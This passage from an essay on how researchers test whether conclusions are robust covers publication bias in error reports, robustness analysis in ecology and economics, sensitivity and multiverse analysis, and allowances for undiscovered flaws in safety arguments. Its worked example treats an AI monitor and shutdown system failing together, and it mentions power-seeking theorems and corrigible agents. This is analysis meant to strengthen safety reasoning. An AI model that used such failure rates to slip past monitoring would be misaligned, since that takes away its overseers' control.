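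### Why known errors are a biased sample

Even a complete list of published corrections wouldn't show how often conclusions survive errors, because whether a conclusion survives affects whether anyone publishes the error. Authors may be more willing to announce a mistake they can repair, while outside critics have more to gain from reporting one that overturns a result.

Suppose 1,000 papers each contain an error in a proof, and the conclusion survives in 900 of them, a true survival rate of 90%. If critics publish 5% of the harmless errors and 50% of the fatal ones, readers will see 45 conclusions that survived and 50 that failed, a survival rate of 47%. If authors instead publish corrections for 30% of the harmless errors and 5% of the fatal ones, readers will see 270 that survived and 5 that failed, a survival rate of 98%.

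Formalization adds another bias, because a project can end with a complete Lean proof only if some version of the theorem is true. Once Lu and colleagues had finished formalizing the theorem behind MIP\* = RE, it was therefore almost certain to have survived in some form, and the same was true of the theorem on natural latents. Projects that stall because a theorem is false are less likely to be showcased.

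Finding an error also depends on how much attention the paper gets, so an error in a paper that few people use may never be found. Two researchers found the false lemma on natural latents because they had planned to prove the theorem themselves, while the error in Feldman's memorization bound went unreported for seven years.

Bianchi and colleagues avoided most of these biases by sampling papers at random, but they didn't check whether each error affected the paper's main conclusion. A better estimate would require experts to check the main argument of every paper in a random sample, including those in which software finds nothing wrong. Even with 200 papers, the estimate would be rough. If ten had a false main result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

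## How researchers test whether a conclusion is robust

Researchers can test a conclusion by changing the assumptions behind it and checking whether it still follows. They can do this even when an audit has found no mistakes in the work. Most of the methods come from biology, statistics and the study of risk rather than from AI.

### Deriving one result from several models

Models in ecology leave out so much that nobody expects them to be true in detail. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed studying each problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a central biological assumption. Levins describes truth found this way as "the intersection of independent lies" and calls a finding a robust theorem when all the models give similar results.

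One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broader range of conditions. Three models support it. One has two distinct habitats, another has a continuous range of conditions, and the third adds a single gene with two variants.

One fragile conclusion is that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. Two quite different models imply it, but in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which may not be true of real species. Extra predators can reverse the result. Suppose a population grows at rate r towards a limit K, while predators remove a fraction p of it per year. The population then settles at K × (1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

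*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) uses simple probability to show why several derivations are better than one. If each step of an argument has an independent chance p of being wrong, all m steps are right with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. For 30 steps with a 1% chance of error each, this probability is about 74%. If there are three independent derivations of this length, the chance that all three contain an error is less than 2%. Wimsatt concludes that fallible thinkers should avoid long chains of reasoning and look for several short, independent routes to the same result.

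Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with the Volterra principle, which concerns poisons that kill both predators and prey. In the simplest model, prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. Two constants, a and b, describe how fast predators catch prey and turn them into offspring. The average populations are

predators = r/a and prey = m/(ab).

Suppose a pesticide lowers r from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises m from 0.2 to 0.3. The number of predators falls by 20%, but the number of prey rises by 50%, even though the pesticide kills both.

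The same model predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. That prediction fails if the model includes any limit on how many prey the environment can support. The Volterra principle still holds with that limit, and it also holds with a limit on how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg's procedure is to find a result that a varied group of models share, identify the common structure that produces it, and work out what both correspond to in the real world. The last step is to find out what would stop the structure from producing the result. A robust theorem is therefore a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the result will occur wherever the structure does.

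### What agreement leaves open

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. A conclusion that all the models imply must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if every model is false, the conclusion can be false too, and people use robustness analysis when they know all their models are false.

Weisberg replies that the evidence comes from elsewhere. Ecologists already have reason to think that equations of this kind can describe real populations, so the equations' consequences probably hold wherever the equations apply. Applying the Volterra principle to a particular lake still requires showing that the predators and prey there affect each other as the models assume. This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. It means that we need observation to show whether the assumptions behind a result are true, because comparing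 models can only show which assumptions the result depends on.

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation, because modellers never manage to replace every false assumption and the models they compare are rarely independent.

Wimsatt had already described a bad case of this in work on group selection, which is natural selection between groups instead of between individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that group selection should rarely matter. Yet in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, it often overwhelmed selection between individuals. Five unrealistic assumptions were common in the models, and each made group selection look weaker. One, for example, allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced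 new groups. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a wish to disprove it can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended robustness analysis for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, and later answered Odenbaugh and Alexandrova in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They agree that comparing models can't replace data and is useful only if the central assumptions are fairly realistic. But they reject the demand to replace every false assumption, because by that standard no model could represent anything.

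Kuorikoski and colleagues give the example of a result that industries cluster in one place only when transport costs are low. Some models assume that the cost rises in a straight line with distance. Others assume that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions realistically make longer journeys more expensive, but they are false in different ways. Since the result holds with either, it probably doesn't depend on what is false in them. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that a whole field does this kind of testing, and its researchers have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile.

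Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticizes the comparison between models and measuring instruments. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that you weigh 300 pounds, you probably do, because your weight causes the readings. But a fact about the world doesn't cause a model to imply it in this way. Harris also argues that models with a common core can't be independent in the sense Kuorikoski and colleagues require, because once one gives a result, we should think it more likely that the next will too.

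*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but defends a more modest benefit. If a result still follows after someone replaces a false assumption, it did not depend on that assumption, so there is one less reason to doubt it. High confidence requires showing that every false assumption is irrelevant. For example, by 2022 the power-seeking theorems no longer required independent rewards or optimal agents, but they still counted every rearrangement of the rewards equally, which is the assumption critics doubt most.

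### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers vary a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. The simplest way is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their best estimates, but this can miss interactions between inputs.

Suppose an AI developer has a monitor to detect dangerous actions and a shutdown system to stop them. An action causes harm only if both fail, and they fail independently. The developer's best estimate is that each fails 1% of the time, but either rate could be as high as 50%.

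| Monitor fails | Shutdown fails | Dangerous actions that cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The worst case is 25%, which occurs when both inputs change at once. Changing one input at a time never gives more than 0.5%, and adding the two increases suggests a worst case of about 1%.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, who have spent decades developing sensitivity analysis, recommend varying all the inputs together, which they call global sensitivity analysis. A computer draws thousands of random combinations of inputs and runs the model on each. The analyst then calculates what share of the variation in the output Y is due to each input Xᵢ:

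Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of the input Xᵢ. If each failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 50%, each accounts for about 43% of the variance by itself. The other 13% or so comes from their interaction.

One-at-a-time testing covers a smaller share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed this with geometry. If all possible combinations form a box with the best estimates at its centre, the combinations reached by changing one input at a time all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the box. With two inputs, that ball is a circle filling 79% of a square, but with ten inputs it fills only 0.25% of the box.

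Global analysis can miss bad cases too. Its results depend on the ranges the analyst chooses, and a range of 0.5% to 2% for both failure rates would have given a worst case of 0.04%. Random sampling also rarely reaches extreme combinations. With ten independent inputs, only one draw in ten billion puts all of them in their worst tenth.

Researchers can look for a breakdown point without saying how likely each value is. Suppose the developer can accept harm from at most 1% of dangerous actions. If the shutdown system fails 2% of the time, the monitor can fail up to 50% of the time. If the shutdown system fails 50% of the time, the monitor can fail only up to 2% of the time. The monitor's breakdown point therefore depends on the shutdown system's failure rate, just as the human error rate at which the off-switch argument fails depends on the robot's confidence. Masten and Poirier call the set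 of these limits a breakdown frontier. Someone still has to judge which side of the frontier the real values are on.

### Changing the structure

Varying the inputs can't reveal that something is missing from the model. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Similarly, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature to estimate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. His range allowed for uncertainty about the inputs, but his model left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about.

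Multiverse analysis tests some of these structural choices by repeating the analysis with every defensible combination of them. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for statistical studies in psychology, where researchers must decide, for example, whom to exclude and how to sort people into groups. Researchers often report the result of only one set of decisions, although others would have been just as reasonable.

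The same approach works for forecasts. The time-horizon method behind *AI 2027* requires choices about how long the first doubling takes, how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, and what shape the curve has. The table gives the number of months from March 2025 to a superhuman coder for twelve combinations of these choices. The calculations leave out AI's help with research.

| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.5 working months, first doubling 4 months | 1.5 working months, first doubling 7 months | 10 working years, first doubling 4 months | 10 working years, first doubling 7 months |
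|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 40 | 70 | 65 | 114 |
| 5% shorter | 32 | 56 | 45 | 79 |
| 10% shorter | 26 | 46 | 33 | 57 |

Three of the twelve combinations give a date by the end of 2027, eight give one within five years, and all twelve give one within ten. Switching any one of the three choices in the slowest version to its fastest setting leaves at least 57 months, while switching all three leaves 26 months.

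These counts are not probabilities, because adding a few slower curves to the table would lower the share of early dates without any new evidence about AI. All twelve versions also omit AI's help with research, which would bring every date forward. A multiverse analysis can include only the alternatives that someone has thought of, so it wouldn't have caught Kelvin's error.

### Allowing for a flaw nobody has found

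Ord and colleagues' formula allows for unnoticed errors by averaging the risk if an argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. If the risk is one in a billion when the argument is sound, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 1 in 100 chance of a flaw |
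|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Retraction rates are one of several rough ways to estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

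Another test is to count the steps in an argument. An influential safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, addressed the fear that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The argument put this risk below two in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

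*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, was wrong. It bases this partly on the finding that about a tenth of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. But those flaws were mostly rounding and transcription errors, and the audits of AI papers also suggest that most errors leave the main conclusion unchanged. If one argument in ten contains an error and one error in a hundred overturns the conclusion, the probability to use in the formula is 1 in 1,000.

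People found errors in the RHIC safety case. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one group of physicists put the risk below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. They changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with their analysis. Later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that the accelerator must be safe because natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, any surviving observers would live on a planet that had escaped. A corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held, but the accelerator had already been running for five years.

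It is even harder to estimate how likely the event is if the argument fails. The natural starting point is the probability you would have given based on all your other evidence, since a failed safety argument doesn't make a catastrophe certain, or even 50% likely. For example, when the lemma about natural latents failed, numerical experiments still supported the main theorem.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* shows that if you are only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can lower the probability you assign to a claim by a factor of at most 100, however small a probability the argument gives.

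One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

The formula can also lower a probability. Suppose an argument implies that an AI catastrophe is 99.9% certain, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and without it you would put the probability at 30%. Your overall probability should then be about 86%. If the argument had implied a probability of 40%, the same doubts would lower it only to 38%. So undiscovered flaws matter most for arguments with extreme conclusions.

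A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three reasons for thinking it couldn't:

- Any black hole it made should evaporate almost at once.
- One that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely.
- Black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

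If three reasons each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. But if there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, the chance would be about a thousand times higher.

### A procedure for theoretical arguments

Someone who wants to test a theoretical argument about AI can combine these methods in five steps.

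1. List the assumptions, including any hidden in the definitions and in the choice of error measure. The list will probably leave out assumptions that nobody noticed making. The false assumption in Feldman's proof, for instance, was inside one of its steps and not among the theorem's stated conditions.

2. Trace where the argument uses each assumption. If no step uses one, the theorem doesn't need it. If a step needs something that isn't on the list, there is a gap, as when Adam's proof needed step sizes that never grow. A reader can still overlook a false step that looks routine. Tracing also can't show whether a different proof could do without an assumption.

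3. Look for an error bound. A valid bound can be too loose to use, like the one for Nayebi's corrigible agents over many rounds. It can also measure error in a way that hides an important difference, as KL divergence did for the two agents who disagreed about a broken channel.

4. Search extreme cases. Make probabilities tiny, tails heavy and samples large, and push several inputs to their limits together. Finding no counterexample proves little, as with the numerical search that seemed to confirm the false lemma about natural latents.

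5. Derive the result another way, preferably with different people, data and code, and without the assumption you trust least. The two derivations may still share a fault, as Kaplan's two estimates of how to scale models did. If nobody can find a second derivation, that isn't strong evidence against the result either, since the theorem on natural latents went ten months without a valid proof and turned out to be true.
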